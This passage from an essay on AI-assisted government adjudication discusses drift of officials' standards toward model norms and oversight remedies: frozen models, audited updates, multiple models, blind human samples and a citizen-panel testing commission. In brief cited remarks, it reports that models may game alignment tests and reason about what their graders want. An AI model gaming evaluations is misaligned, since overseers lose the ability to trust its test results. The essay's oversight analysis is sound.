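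Freezing the model doesn't stop officials from moving towards it. If a frozen AI is at 5 on the scale in the illustration, referees with no outside standard also end up at 5, while referees with the outside standard stop at 3.75. The agency therefore has to be confident of the model's norms when it freezes the model, but current tests can't fully establish what those norms are. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that good results on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to game them. Testing for a stricter reading of a statute is much easier, because the agency can inspect the model's answers on real files.

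A frozen model also becomes outdated as the law changes and better models appear. The sensible compromise is to allow updates but make each one a formal decision. Before switching, the agency could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 closed files. If the new version recommends payment in 40 fewer of them, lawyers can read the files on which the two versions differ and find out whether the new one used more of the evidence or applied a different standard. Someone with authority would then approve or reject the update and publish the reasons, so that any change in the standard would be deliberate.

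### Using several models

If models from different companies have different leanings, using several might cancel some of them out. In the illustration, three AIs with pushes of 1, 1 and −0.5 have an average push of 0.5, so referees who followed their average would drift half as fast as referees who followed one AI with a push of 1. If all three AIs had a push of 1, using three would not slow the drift.

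Real models probably share some leanings and differ in others. Frazier and Reddie cite tests by The Washington Post in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half of the time, while ChatGPT-5.5 leaned left in the vast majority of cases. Even with such differences, the models' errors wouldn't necessarily cancel, because companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. Højmark and colleagues also note that training versions of several companies' models reason about what their grader wants.

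Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. If two of three recommend paying the man with the back injury, the split suggests that the case depends on a choice the law leaves open. The agency could then suspend the minimum standard for that case and let the referee decide without having to justify a departure. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the standard is sound, since all three models could have drifted in the same direction.

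### Keeping some decisions blind

Decisions by people who haven't seen the AI's output can provide the outside standard that the illustration needs. The agency could check for drift by comparing the decisions of referees who use the AI with the same random sample of unaided decisions that would reveal a loss of skill.

Small samples will miss moderate drift. Suppose referees working without the AI refuse 40 per cent of claims and those working with it refuse 46 per cent. With 200 blind decisions, the standard error of the 40 per cent figure is about 3.5 points, so the 6-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the gap is unlikely to be chance.

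The result also depends on what the agency does with these decisions. If it uses them only to retrain the AI, and they pull the AI 0.1 of the way back to 0 in each round, the AI and the referees both settle at 10. That is better than 20 and 15, but the gap between them disappears even though both are still wrong. If the same pull acts on both the referees and the AI, they settle at 5 and about 6.7.

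A referee who has used the AI for five years doesn't forget its norms as soon as they stop using it. In the writing experiments, the assistant's views carried over into participants' survey answers. Some of the blind referees should therefore be newly qualified or come from offices that don't use the AI. The agency should also keep a set of files decided before it adopted the AI. Those decisions will contain old mistakes, but the AI can't have influenced them.

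### A public body to compare models with the public

Frazier and Reddie propose a federal Commission on Public AI Use that would test the models that American government bodies use. Expert committees would write realistic cases for each field, such as policing or the courts, and keep them secret until the test. A panel of citizens chosen by lot would study the facts and arguments, decide each case and give reasons. The models would receive the same material, and the commission would score them on how closely their results and reasoning matched the panel's. Models that scored well would have an advantage in government purchasing. To protect the commission from political control, its members would serve staggered six-year terms and no party could hold more than a bare majority of seats.

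The commission could expose several kinds of drift by testing every new version, since a vendor's update or a secret instruction that changed a model's reasoning might lower its score. Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that the score rewards similarity to the public rather than good reasoning, that companies might train their models to raise it, and that on issues such as abortion there is no single public view to match. On technical questions such as the limit for ozone, the panel would depend heavily on how the experts presented the facts.

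A further problem for an AI floor is that officials have to apply the law. A panel of citizens might well agree to hear an appeal filed one day late because the appellant was in hospital, even if the statute allows no exceptions. A model that dismissed the appeal would then lose points for following the statute. The commission would therefore be more useful for questions that the law leaves to an official's judgment. On those questions, it could show the agency how a model's priorities differ from the public's without requiring the agency to adopt either.

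Even if nobody can pack a panel chosen by lot, as Frazier and Reddie argue, its members will increasingly be people who use the same few models at work and at home. If those models have moved the public's views in the same direction as officials' views, a new panel will agree with the AI, and the commission will find no drift. The commission could guard against this by putting some of the same secret cases to a new panel every few years and publishing how the public's own answers had changed.
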